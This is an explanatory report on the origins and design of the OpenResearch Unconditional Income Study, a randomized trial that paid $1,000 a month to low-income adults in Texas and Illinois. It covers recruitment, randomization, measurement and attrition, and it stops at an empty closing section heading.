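# The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study: Origins and Design

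## From Sam Altman's 2016 proposal to the OpenResearch study

The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS) was a randomized trial of monthly cash payments to low-income adults in the United States. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organizations paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Nobody had to do anything in return. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory, ran the study with academics from four universities. It grew out of a project that Sam Altman, now chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, started in 2016 while president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley company that funds and advises start-ups.

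A basic income is regular, unconditional cash for everyone. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but goes only to a chosen group, usually people with low incomes. ORUS paid a guaranteed income, although its organizers called it a basic income study for years and the press often still does. Participants had to be 21 to 40 years old, with a household income of no more than three times the US federal poverty level. Elizabeth Rhodes, the study's research director, said in an interview excerpted by Basic Income Today, "So technically, this is not a UBI", or universal basic income.

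In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups will be about equal in age, health, ambition and bad luck, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the payment. If researchers simply compared people on cash aid with people not on it, the differences would mostly reflect the reasons the first group needed aid.

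A trial of a real basic income would have to pay everyone in a place and compare whole places with each other. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association that follows such experiments, the team rejected this design in 2017 because it could not afford to include enough places to detect an effect. The researchers also argued that the money would change little for richer people, who would pay it back in taxes under most proposals.

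### Altman's call and the Oakland pilot

Y Combinator announced a research arm, YC Research, in October 2015. In the blog post *Basic Income*, published on January 27, Altman (2016) offered to fund a study through YC Research. He was "fairly confident" that the country would one day adopt some version of a basic income, "as technology continues to eliminate traditional jobs and massive new wealth gets created". He wanted to know beforehand whether people with a secure income would play video games or make new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would create more economic value than they received.

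Altman wrote that he and his colleagues were far from experts, and he left nearly everything for whoever took the job to decide. He was interested in choosing some participants who were "driven and talented but come from poor backgrounds", in addition to people selected at random. Results from such a group would not apply to low-income people in general, and the later designs do not include one.

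Rhodes was finishing a doctorate in social work and political science when she saw the post, according to Fortune (2024). Her research at the University of Michigan was on health and education services in the slums of Nairobi. On May 31, Altman (2016) announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* that she had been chosen for the job over more than 1,000 other applicants. The announcement, which Rhodes also signed, introduced a short pilot in Oakland, California, to work out how to pay people, collect data and draw a random sample.

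In Knibbs's *Can a Bay Area Startup Incubator Reinvent Income?*, an interview from June 2016, Rhodes said that the pilot could not answer any research questions, because nobody would quit a job for six to twelve months of payments. The team also planned to change its procedures, and perhaps the payment amount, during the pilot, and to keep the pilot's data out of the full study.

Sources differ on how many people the pilot paid. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Y Combinator Wants to Test a Revolutionary Economic Idea* that the plan was for fewer than 100, and Kim, writing for the news site Inverse, narrowed that to 30 to 50 people at $1,500 or $2,000 a month. The pilot ended up paying fewer than ten, as BIEN reported in 2018. Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley* also describes "a handful of recipients", at $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Inverse's *A Five-Year Basic Income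 Experiment Is Happening in the U.S* gives 30 to 50 recipients, but that figure matches the 2016 plan so closely that it is probably the plan repeated.

The pilot stayed small largely because the team had trouble making sure that people who accepted the cash would not lose means-tested benefits, which shrink or stop when a household's income rises. The same concern later shaped the rules on who could join ORUS.

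### The draft design, the delay and the new name

By June 2017 the outline of ORUS was in place. *Basic Income Project*, a set of slides by Rhodes (2017), proposed giving $1,000 a month to at least 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 in two states. Most would receive it for three years and a small subset for five. That September Rhodes released a full draft, *Basic Income Research Proposal* (2017), for comment. According to BIEN, the draft already called for 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month and 2,000 to receive a tentative $50. Stanford University's Center on Poverty and Inequality was the academic partner, and Rhodes hoped to begin in early 2018.

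In August 2018, the start of the study, by then titled "Making Ends Meet", was postponed to 2019. University ethics boards and state agencies had to approve the work, and the team had to settle how the payments would affect recipients' taxes and benefits. "It's harder to give away money than you might think," Rhodes told *Wired*, in remarks repeated in Gizmodo's *Y Combinator Plans to Start Doling Out $60 Million Next Year*. The study was also short of money, and Watterson (2018) reported in *Y Combinator Hits Bumps along the Way to Testing Universal Basic Income* that it would not start until it was fully funded.

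Enrollment began in October 2019, after Altman had left the presidency of Y Combinator. In early 2020, YC Research became Open Research Lab, according to tax filings reproduced in *Open Research Lab*, an entry in Impala's database of non-profits. The organization is now called OpenResearch.

| Date of plan | Length of payments | Monthly amount | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 5 years | Enough to live on, no figure | One area or the whole country |
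| June 2017 | 3 years for most, 5 for a few | $1,000 | Regions in two states |
| September 2017 | 3 to 5 years | $1,000, or $50 for comparison | Two states, not yet public |
| August 2018 | 3 or 5 years | $1,000, or $50 for comparison | Two states, undecided |
| Final design | 3 years for all | $1,000, or $50 for comparison | Parts of Texas and Illinois |

The payment amount and the two-state plan changed little after mid-2017. The main loss was the group that would have received payments for five years. People who can count on five years of payments may be more willing to retrain or leave a job than people who can count on three, and the researchers could have measured the difference by including both groups in one trial.

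### Why the researchers wanted a trial

Altman based his case on automation. In the May 2016 announcement, he and his colleagues acknowledged that a basic income looked hard to pay for at the time, but they expected technology to make the payments necessary while also creating abundance and lowering the cost of living. Rhodes also discussed automation in her first interviews. Her 2017 slides still began with "labor market changes", followed by deep poverty and a safety net unable to meet current or future needs.

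*Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, the research plan made public by Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues, leaves automation out of its introduction. The researchers begin with inequality, noting that the share of US income going to the bottom half has fallen by over a third since the late 1960s. They then describe the safety net as a patchwork that is hard to navigate, that many eligible people never use, and that withdraws benefits as families start to earn. Their last reason for the study is that they considered the existing evidence on cash aid old, flawed or drawn from very different settings. ORUS was well suited to these questions about poverty policy in the present economy. It provides only indirect evidence about a future in which automation has eliminated jobs, because the people it paid could still look for work in an ordinary labor market.

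The old evidence came mostly from the negative income tax. Under that scheme the government pays people whose income falls below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. The US government ran four randomized experiments with it between 1968 and 1980. Vivalt and colleagues summarize the reviews that combined them:

| Group | Fall in annual hours worked |
|---|---|
| Men | 5% to 7.9% |
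| Single women with children | 7% to 13.2% |
| Married women with children | 17% to 21.1% |

These numbers mix two effects. Extra money lets people afford to work less, which economists call the income effect. A payment that shrinks as earnings rise also reduces how much people gain from each hour of work. ORUS paid the same sum whatever a person earned, so it comes much closer to measuring the income effect alone.

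The team also wanted to avoid the mistakes of the earlier trials. Selection into those trials was not fully random, and staff made errors assigning people to groups. Some of the people selected never took part, and the groups lost members at different rates, so the remaining members were no longer comparable. Participants also misreported their income. A family that hid some of its earnings received a larger payment and appeared to work less than it did. ORUS participants had no such reason to hide earnings from the program, and the researchers could check many of their answers against wage reports that employers file with the state.

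According to BIEN, a reported rise in divorce in the old experiments helped opponents discredit the whole idea, though later researchers disputed the finding and it did not replicate.

Newer studies also left gaps in the evidence. Some were of lottery winners, who are not typical of people on low incomes. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, but the 2019 payment was only $1,606. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month for two years, but midway through, the government changed the unemployment benefit rules, which mainly affected the comparison group.

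### Who did what

Five investigators designed ORUS: Rhodes at OpenResearch, the economist Eva Vivalt at the University of Toronto, the political scientist David Broockman at the University of California, Berkeley, the health economist Sarah Miller at the University of Michigan, and Alexander Bartik. Patrick Krause of OpenResearch co-wrote the results papers with them. Sandra Smith of Harvard and Jessica Wiederspan led the in-depth interviews.

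Bartik, an assistant professor of economics at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, is one of the study's principal investigators. He is first author on its household finances paper, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The team linked its surveys to Experian credit records to trace how much of the money people spent, saved or used to pay down debt. Bartik also co-wrote the employment paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), and a later paper on family life, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026).

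The two non-profits, one in each state, recruited the participants and ran the cash program. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center enrolled people and conducted the long interviews. The university's *Basic Income Study*, a page written before fieldwork began, describes a plan to approach about 3,500 households in order to interview about 3,000 people. The University of Chicago's Inclusive Economy Lab supported the project at every stage, according to Bartik and colleagues.

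### Money and independence

Private donors paid for most of the study, but no primary document shows how much each gave. Cotter's *Research update* (2023) for OpenResearch lists funding from philanthropists, entrepreneurs, foundations and businesses, along with grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge the National Science Foundation (grant 2149344) and unnamed private donors. Bartik and colleagues also acknowledge a grant from J-PAL, a poverty research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

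The dollar figures come from the press and do not quite agree. The 19th, a news organization, reports that Altman and OpenAI together gave more than $24 million. A University of Toronto departmental newsletter credits $24 million to OpenAI alone. The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study* puts the total at $60 million and reports that Altman gave $14 million and raised the rest from others. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* also lists $14 million from Altman, along with $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab. If Altman gave $14 million and The 19th is right, OpenAI gave about $10 million.

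Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for 36 months comes to $36 million, and paying 2,000 people $50 a month over the same period adds $3.6 million. A total of $60 million is plausible once surveys and staff are included, and in 2018 Y Combinator expected to spend that amount.

Altman still sits on OpenResearch's three-member board with Rhodes and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark, according to its *About us* page. The organization is independent of Y Combinator, and The 19th describes it as run independently of Altman and OpenAI too. That description is hard to reconcile fully with a board on which Altman, a major donor, and Rhodes, the study's research director, hold two of the three seats.

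There is little sign that donors used this position to steer the research. During the long pilot, Rhodes wrote to Oakland's mayor that the slow pace was "frustrating for funders" but good for the research, which suggests impatience more than control. Four of the five investigators hold university posts, and the team published its analysis plan in advance. OpenResearch's advisers include Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income. The published findings were also unlikely to please advocates, since Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients worked one to two hours a week less and did not move into better jobs.

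## Who took part and how the payments were assigned

### Eligibility and the protection of other benefits

Participants had to be 21 to 40 years old, have a Social Security number, and live in one of the study counties. Their household income in the previous year could not exceed 300% of the federal poverty level (FPL). The counties were around Chicago in northern Illinois and around Dallas and Fort Worth in north central Texas. Vivalt and colleagues count ten counties in Texas and nine in Illinois, and the same numbers appear on Pathways to Work, a US government website that rates employment programs. Bartik and colleagues counted nine in each state in 2024, and some press reports give ten in each.

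The non-profits excluded people on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal program for disabled and elderly people who have very little money. They also excluded anyone who lived with an SSI recipient, lived in public housing or had a housing voucher. Vivalt and colleagues explain in their research plan that an extra $1,000 a month could have made these people lose their SSI or housing aid, and that getting back on those programs can take years. The non-profits also excluded people on Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), a federal program for disabled people with a work history. According to Bartik and colleagues, people on SSDI already had a steady cash income of the kind the study was meant to test. About a third of participants still reported some disability.

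Other benefits posed the same problem on a smaller scale, and for these the organizers tried to change the rules. In 2019, after a campaign led by the non-profits, the Illinois legislature passed SB 1735. The bill requires state agencies to ignore money from a research study when deciding who qualifies for benefits, as long as the state's general revenue does not fund the study and federal law allows it. It protected food stamps (SNAP), cash welfare for families (TANF), child care assistance, Medicaid and help with energy bills. The Chicago Housing Authority also agreed not to count the payments as income, but housing authorities elsewhere had not agreed to this.

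Texas, unlike Illinois, passed no law to protect participants' benefits. The payments did not put Medicaid or energy assistance at risk there, but a participant could lose food stamps or TANF. Pathways to Work refers to protective legislation in the "study sites", but only Illinois had it. In both states the payments counted as gifts from a non-profit, so participants owed no income tax on them.

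A Texan who lost food stamps gained less than the full payment. The average loss seems to have been small. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the larger payments reduced benefits by about $260 a year across both states, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Recruitment

From August 2019 the non-profits sent letters to 1,138,130 addresses. They sent 69% of the letters to people who looked eligible in a commercial database of names, ages and incomes. The other 31% went to randomly chosen addresses, because such databases miss people who have recently moved or lost a job. Each letter described a new program paying "$50 or more" a month for three years and included a link to a short eligibility survey. The survey was completed by 38,823 people, or about one for every 29 addresses, and 12,745 of them were eligible.

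Letters brought in 87% of the eventual participants. To reach people who might ignore a letter, the non-profits also advertised on Facebook, Instagram, and Fresh EBT, a phone app that food stamp recipients use to check their balance. Fresh EBT ads brought in about 12% of participants and the social media ads about 1%.

The researchers deliberately chose a sample that was poorer and more urban than the eligible population. Large urban counties are home to 28% of eligible households nationally but 53% of participants, because interviewing people in cities costs less. The table, which uses figures from Vivalt and colleagues, reweights the eligible population to match the sample's mix of incomes and county types.

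| | Eligible, whole US | Eligible, study counties | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 69% | 67% | 79% |
| Women | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| College degree | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 44% | 38% | 47% |
| Black | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 26% | 22% |
| Any children | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| Average household income | $30,611 | $31,210 | $29,942 |

The researchers conclude that participants resemble the eligible population but are somewhat more likely to rent, have a degree and be women. Compared with the study counties alone, they are also more likely to be white.

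A table like this cannot show whether people who answer such a letter are more organized, more trusting or shorter of money than their neighbors. Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences like these. Volunteering makes it less certain that other low-income people would respond to the payments in the same way, but it does not bias the comparison between the treatment and control groups, since everyone in both groups volunteered.

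The researchers randomized the number of letters each address received, from one to four, and the value of the gift card for completing the survey, from nothing to $20. This let them partly test whether people who needed more persuading to join responded differently to the payments, since sending more letters should recruit more of these people. People assigned one or two letters cut back their work more than people assigned three or more. Recruits from the food stamp app, who were poorer, did not cut back significantly. If these patterns are real, the study may overstate how much low-income people in general would cut back. Vivalt and colleagues advise against relying on these patterns because the subgroups are small.

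Mailed invitations to volunteer do not reach people without an address, so the study cannot show how a guaranteed income would affect homeless people, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024). The age limit also rules out conclusions about older adults.

### A scattered sample

The researchers wanted participants to be strangers to one another. If people receiving $1,000 lent money to people receiving $50, or talked them into changing jobs, the two groups would grow more alike and the measured effect would shrink. The non-profits therefore spread the letters over six waves in eight months. The researchers also admitted no more than two households per census block and 20 per census tract.

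Because participants were spread over 19 counties, the study also could not measure the effects of giving $1,000 a month to everyone on a low income in a city. Under such a policy, landlords might raise rents, employers might have to offer higher wages, and attitudes toward work might shift, but a thousand scattered recipients are too few to cause any of this. Some recipients may also have given money to relatives who would have received their own payments under a real policy.

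Vivalt and colleagues accept these limits, and estimate that the alternative of paying everyone in whole places would probably have cost billions of dollars.

### The first draw: into the program or out of it

The study had more eligible applicants than it could pay, so the researchers held two random draws. The first determined who would be invited into the program.

They began by grouping applicants by age, sex, race and their answers to key questions in the eligibility survey. They then drew at random within each group, taking a larger share from some groups than from others in order to meet three quotas:

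- At least 20% of participants had to be non-Hispanic white, at least 20% Black and at least 20% Hispanic.
- At least 30% had to have incomes below the FPL and at least 30% incomes between one and two times the FPL, with no more than 25% above that.
- The share of women had to be roughly the same as in the eligible population, about 62%.

The draw selected 6,133 people for the program and left out 9,504. Of those left out, 5,266 had agreed to share official records such as wage reports. They form the administrative-data comparison group, which received no payments and answered no further surveys.

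The researchers use this group to check the control group. Controls received $50 a month, answered monthly surveys and knew that researchers were following them, and any of these might have changed their behavior. If their wage records look like those of people left alone, the study itself probably had little effect on their work. The quotas left the comparison group with too many people from the higher income bands, so the researchers reweight it. They also have to adjust for enrollment, because fewer than half of the people invited into the program enrolled.

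The researchers originally planned to use this group in the main analysis too, as extra controls for the people receiving $1,000. They dropped the idea after calculating that it would improve precision by only about 2%.

### Enrollment and the pandemic

The University of Michigan's interviewers called each person they were trying to reach up to 12 times in the first three weeks, then kept trying at longer intervals. By March 14, 2020, about five months after enrollment began, they had enrolled 1,317 people face to face. The next day the university banned in-person research because of COVID-19, and enrollment stopped for about six weeks. It resumed by phone in late April, and the remaining 1,683 people had joined by October 6.

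The interviewers could ask nearly all the same questions by phone, but they could not give the cognitive tests or measure height, weight and blood pressure, so more than half of the participants have no starting values for these measures. The switch to phone interviews should not bias the main comparison, because nobody had yet been assigned to $1,000 or $50, and people enrolled by phone had the same chance of the larger payment as people enrolled in person.

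Everyone received $50 a month from the day they enrolled, in some cases for about a year before the second draw. During this time the researchers surveyed them every month, which provided detailed information about each person before the larger payments began.

### The second draw: $1,000 or $50

Once all 3,000 people had enrolled, the researchers assigned a third of them to $1,000 a month. A simple lottery would have been fair, but it could by bad luck have put noticeably more parents or more unemployed people in one group. They used a more elaborate procedure to make that unlikely:

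1. They put participants who knew each other, or who shared an address, into a cluster that would receive the same payment. Bartik (2020), in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the study's public registration, lists 18 clusters of two people and two of three. The other 2,958 participants each counted as a cluster of one.
2. They set aside 300 people in each state as a waitlist, in random order.
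3. They sorted everyone else by state, race or ethnicity, and income band. Within each category they formed blocks of three people who were as similar as possible on several dozen characteristics.
4. In each block, a computer picked one person at random for $1,000 and left the other two at $50.
5. They then took people from the top of each state's waitlist until exactly a third of that state's participants were in the treatment group. One state had 1,503 participants and so needed 501. If the blocks had supplied 401, the first 100 people on the waitlist would have made up the difference.
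6. Finally, they compared the two groups on several dozen characteristics. If the groups differed too much, they threw out the whole draw and started again.

For the last step, the researchers used p-values. A p-value here is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, so a low value indicates a lopsided draw. The researchers set a minimum p-value for each characteristic, with higher minimums for the characteristics that mattered most. A draw failed if any characteristic's p-value fell below its minimum.

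The researchers also tested all the characteristics in each outcome area jointly, but their descriptions of this test appear to contain a mistake. According to the research plan, they rejected a draw if the joint p-value was "over 0.25", and Appendix C of the employment paper by Vivalt and colleagues repeats the wording. That rule would discard the best-balanced draws and keep the worst. Bartik and colleagues write that the cutoff applied to the F statistic, from which the joint p-value is calculated. A high F statistic does signal imbalance, but it averages about 1 in a simple lottery, so a ceiling of 0.25 would be very strict. The researchers most likely rejected draws with a joint p-value under 0.25.

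The treatment and control groups were very similar. The employment paper compares them on 34 characteristics and finds no difference with a p-value below 0.13. The main exception, reported in the household finance paper, is that the treatment group's average net worth was several thousand dollars lower. A few control participants with valuable real estate seem to account for this, since the medians differ by less than $5.

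Throwing out draws could change some people's chances of getting the $1,000. For example, putting someone with a very unusual income in the smaller group might make most draws look unbalanced, leaving that person with less than a one-in-three chance. To check, the researchers ran the procedure 1,000 times on a computer and found no sign that anyone's chances differed from one in three.

Almost everyone then received the payment they were assigned in the draw. The non-profits removed one person from the treatment group for threatening to harm someone, and filled the place from the waitlist.

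### What the trial compares

Recruits knew that they would receive "$50 or more" and that chance would decide the amount, but they were not told that some people would get $1,000 a month. Vivalt and colleagues give two reasons for withholding this. People who knew they had missed out on $1,000 might have resented it, changed their behavior or left the study. The prospect of so much money might also have pressured people into joining research they would otherwise have refused. The wording probably affected who signed up as well, since an open offer of $1,000 a month would attract many people who would not respond to an offer of $50.

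Paying the control group $50 a month helped keep its members answering surveys. ORUS therefore compared $1,000 a month with $50, a difference of $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, equal to about 38% of the average participant's household income before the study. The researchers divide by $950 when they calculate how much of each extra dollar people spent or how much less they earned. Comparing the two groups leaves out any effects of the $50 itself, which is another reason the administrative-data comparison group includes people who received nothing.

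The non-profits told participants from the start that the payments would last three years, and reminded them repeatedly during the final year. A lifetime guarantee might make people more willing to leave a job, as the abandoned five-year payments might have done. It might also make them less willing, because they would not need to take time off before the money ran out. Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge that permanent payments could have different effects, but argue that a three-year trial can still inform current policy debates.

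The first $1,000 payments went out in November 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were widely available. Both groups lived through the same pandemic, so comparing them is still fair, but the effect of extra cash in that first year may not be typical. Vivalt and colleagues say their main estimates rely mostly on data from 2022 and 2023, with the most weight on 2023.

### Why there were two controls for every recipient

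ORUS had twice as many controls as recipients because controls were much cheaper, although for a fixed number of participants, a trial is most precise when its two groups are the same size.

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance. For a difference between two averages, it equals the standard deviation of the outcome multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups and that everyone responds. The table also includes the smallest effect that a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

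| Group sizes ($1,000 / $50) | Standard error, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable effect | Cost of payments over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 2,000 (ORUS) | 0.0387 | 0.108 | $39.6 million |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.0365 | 0.102 | $56.7 million |
| 1,048 / 1,048 | 0.0437 | 0.122 | $39.6 million |

Equal groups of 1,500 would have reduced the standard error by about 6%, but paying the larger amount to 500 more people would have cost an extra $17.1 million. With the actual payment budget, equal groups would have produced clearly less precise estimates than ORUS did.

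Each control costs money to recruit and interview, so an even larger control group would not necessarily have been better. The most efficient ratio of controls to recipients is the square root of the cost of a recipient divided by the cost of a control. If the study cost the $60 million reported in the press, and everything beyond the payments went to recruiting and surveying participants, that work cost about $6,800 per participant. A recipient then cost about five times as much as a control, and the most efficient ratio was about 2.2 controls per recipient.

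The study's estimates are often more precise than this formula implies, because the researchers adjust for what they knew about each person beforehand. For example, weekly working hours in the control group had a standard deviation of 19.8, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.77 hours, but Vivalt and colleagues report 0.63.

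## What was measured and who stopped answering

### Interviews, web surveys and time diaries

Interviewers from the University of Michigan questioned every participant they could reach at three points. The baseline was at enrollment. The midline ran from April 3 to August 2, 2022, about 18 months into the $1,000 payments, and the endline ran from March 30 to August 15, 2023, about 30 months in. Vivalt and colleagues scheduled the endline a few months before the last payment so that it would not pick up changes people made because the money was about to stop. Some people may have started adjusting anyway, since the non-profits began reminding them of the end date a year before it.

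Participants earned $50 for a long interview. At midline and endline, the researchers added a randomly chosen bonus of $0, $25 or $50 for keeping the appointment. To shorten the interviews, they moved some questions to online surveys that paid $15 to $30 each, three after the midline and four after the endline.

Because two interviews a year apart miss most of what happens in between, the researchers also sent participants a short web survey every month and paid them $10 for each response. The surveys covered working hours, job search, job quality, training, housing and other topics. Most topics came up several times a year, so a person who skipped one month could still supply the information later.

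People are poor at remembering how they spent an ordinary week, so participants also kept time diaries in a phone app. On one randomly chosen weekday and one randomly chosen weekend day each month, they filled in a 24-hour calendar in 15-minute steps and received $5 for each day. They could enter two activities at once, and the researchers split the time equally between them. Someone who cooked from 6:00 to 6:30 with the television on, then watched until 7:00, counted as doing 15 minutes of housework and 45 minutes of leisure. In the diaries, the treatment group reported about 12 minutes less paid work a day than the control group, or 1.4 hours a week, and the survey questions on working hours gave the same figure. Both methods rely on self-reports, so a wish to appear hard-working could distort both.

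In-depth interviews with a subset of participants help explain the numbers. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment describe Bethany, who left her job to homeschool three children, and Tessa, who had a brain injury and quit a warehouse job that was damaging her health. A yes-or-no question about employment would record the same change for both. The interviews cannot show how common either story was. The researchers also used them to check whether people understood the program, and Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that participants disbelieved the end date.

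### Wage and education records

Employers in Illinois and Texas report each employee's earnings to the state unemployment insurance (UI) agency every quarter, so these records do not depend on participants' memory or honesty. They leave out independent contractors, most self-employed people and gig workers such as ride-share drivers. They also leave out jobs in other states, so a participant who moved and found work there would look jobless.

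The researchers needed consent to use the records, so they asked for it in the first online eligibility survey and again at enrollment, before anyone knew who would get $1,000. By endline, 87.5% of participants had agreed. Among those who agreed, the researchers found 71% in the Illinois records and 73% in the Texas records. Most of the others could not be matched because they had not given a full Social Security number, which was optional. The researchers could match nearly everyone who gave one. The wage data therefore cover 1,907 people, fewer than two-thirds of the 3,000 participants. Consent and match rates were very similar in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison should still be fair, but it applies only to the people in the records.

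For education, the researchers used the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment and degree records from 97% of US colleges. It does not cover informal courses or most job training, so they relied on surveys for those.

### Debt, savings and net worth

To find out whether people saved the money, Bartik and colleagues estimated net worth, which is everything a household owns minus everything it owes. They used credit reports to measure the debts of participants who had consented, and survey answers for everyone else. Credit reports show loans, card balances and missed payments, but not bank balances, property or money owed to relatives, so the researchers relied on what participants told them about those.

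The net worth estimate is imprecise. According to Vivalt and colleagues, the treatment group ended up with about $1,000 less net worth than the control group, or $2,000 less excluding real estate, which few participants owned. The confidence interval extends up to a gain of about $5,000. The treatment group received $34,200 more per person over three years, so the data are consistent with people saving none of it or as much as about 15%.

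The spending data have a larger gap. Of each extra dollar, Vivalt and colleagues can trace about 32 cents to higher spending and 29 cents to lower household earnings. Net worth barely changed, which leaves 41 cents unexplained. People underreport spending in most surveys. The US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, for example, captures only about 73% of comparable spending in the national accounts. When the researchers scale up each type of spending to correct for this, the unexplained part falls to 21 cents. They conclude that most of the missing money was probably spent.

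### Why surveys and wage records disagree about employment

The choice of source matters most for employment. The table shows the estimates in the September 2025 revision of the employment paper, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Surveys | Wage records | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in employment, percentage points | 2.2 (1.2) | 6.6 (2.0) | 3.9 (1.7) |
| Control group employed | 74% | 61% | 63% |
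| Fall in yearly wages | $1,200 ($800) | $1,700 ($900) | $1,600 ($900) |
| People in the employment estimate | 2,962 | 1,907 | 2,275 |

Differences in who was included explain little of the gap. When the researchers restrict the survey estimate to people who agreed to share their records, the fall is still only about 3 points.

Participants' survey answers show no sign that the payments led people to swap regular jobs for gig or contract work, a change that would look like leaving work in the wage records. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that the survey answers may differ from the wage records because they are noisier. The researchers also found that the treatment group came to value work more and to judge people without jobs more harshly, which could have made some members reluctant to admit that they had stopped working.

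Moves out of state may explain a little of the gap, since the treatment group was 1.9 points more likely to move to a different labor market. Chance may also explain some of it, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 3 to 10 points for the wage records and from about zero to 5 for the surveys.

The researchers prefer the pooled estimate. They estimate the effect separately from wage records for everyone they could match and from survey answers for people who did not consent, then average the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. About 700 people who consented but could not be found in the records are in neither group.

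The published standard errors imply that this method gives about 30% of the weight to the roughly 370 people who did not consent. For this group to bring the average decline down from 6.6 to 3.9 points, the payments must have appeared to raise its employment by about 3 points, and an estimate from so few people is very uncertain. The evidence that employment fell is fairly strong, since both main sources show a decline, but 3.9 points is best read as a compromise between their estimates.

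### How many people stopped answering

Attrition is the loss of participants who stop answering. If people drop out at random, attrition only makes a trial less precise. Differential attrition, in which the two groups lose different shares of their members, is more serious. It was one of the faults of the negative income tax experiments.

| Survey | Share who answered | Gap between the groups, percentage points |
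|---|---|---|
| Midline interview | 97% | 1.7 |
| Endline interview | 96% | 3.2 |
| Web surveys, year 1 | 98% | Not significant |
| Web surveys, year 2 | 96% | Not significant |
| Web surveys, year 3 | 94% | 4.3 |

The treatment group had a higher response rate in both interviews. The web figures overstate participation because they count anyone who completed at least one survey in the year. The online surveys that followed the long interviews had somewhat lower response rates, of 89% to 95%. The time diaries had the largest gaps between the groups: 4.4 percentage points in the first year, 7.5 in the second and 6.5 in the third.

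These response rates are very good for a study that followed people for three years or more, especially since nobody had to answer to keep receiving the monthly payments. Vivalt and colleagues think the $50 a month kept the control group answering. They point to Baby's First Years, a trial that paid low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month and also had high response rates. ORUS cannot test this explanation because everyone it surveyed received a monthly payment.

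The long baseline period also helped. The researchers expected dropout to be highest in the first few months, so they waited until those months had passed before assigning anyone to $1,000. People who lost interest early did so without knowing their group. The researchers could also use each person's response record up to that point to balance the two groups in the second draw.

At enrollment, each participant named two people who would know how to reach them. The researchers kept the monthly surveys short and mixed dull questions with more interesting ones. They followed up on missing answers by email and text, then by phone, and finally with postcards that looked handwritten.

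The people who kept answering still looked similar across the two groups. In the third year of web surveys, for example, respondents in the treatment group had worked 21.4 hours a week at baseline, compared with 22.2 in the control group. The dropouts differed more. Those from the treatment group had worked 34 hours a week at baseline, compared with 22 for those from the control group. But only about 30 people in the treatment group had dropped out by then, too few to upset the overall balance.

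### How much a small gap can matter

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how far differential attrition could have distorted a result. The method assumes that the larger payment never made anyone less willing to answer. If so, every control who answered would also have answered on $1,000 a month, but some people in the treatment group answered only because of the larger payment. These extra respondents have no counterparts in the control group and can't be identified, so the method removes the same number of people from the treatment group's respondents, dropping those with the highest outcomes in one calculation and those with the lowest in another.

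The following example is an illustration, not a study result. It uses the endline response rates and OpenResearch's figures for employment at the end of the program, 72% in the treatment group and 74% in the control group.

1. An overall response rate of 96% and a gap of 3.2 points imply that about 98.1% of the treatment group and 94.9% of the control group answered.
2. The surplus is (98.1 − 94.9) / 98.1, or 3.26% of the treatment group members who answered.
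3. Suppose that everyone in the surplus had a job. Without them, employment in the treatment group is (72 − 3.26) / (100 − 3.26), or 71.1%. The effect is then −2.9 points.
4. Suppose instead that nobody in the surplus had a job. Employment is then 72 / (100 − 3.26), or 74.4%, and the effect is +0.4 points.

The simple difference in employment is −2 points, but with attrition alone the effect could be anywhere from −2.9 to +0.4 points, before allowing for chance. The 3-point gap is larger than the estimated effect, though it would hardly matter if the payments had cut employment by 20 points.

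Vivalt and colleagues publish much tighter bounds, mainly because they combine all the survey rounds. A person counts if they answered even once, so only 38 of the 3,000 participants are missing. For employment in the surveys, both bounds round to a fall of 2 points, though the more favorable one is not statistically significant. For the wage records, the bounds are falls of 8 and 5 points, and both are significant. Those bounds correct only for the small difference in match rates between the groups. They do not show how the payments affected the third of participants who are missing from the records.

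The time-diary results are less robust. They show the treatment group spending about 6 more minutes a day on social leisure, but the bounds run from 2 minutes less to 9 minutes more. The finding that people did less paid work is more robust, with bounds of 6 and 18 minutes less a day.

The researchers also compared how much each group had changed since baseline. This comparison assumes that the remaining members of the two groups would have followed similar trends without the payments, even if the groups were not alike. In another check, they used only the long interviews. Most of the main findings survived these tests. The survey estimate for employment stayed about the same size but was not statistically significant when they compared changes since baseline.

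### Outside ratings and other pilots

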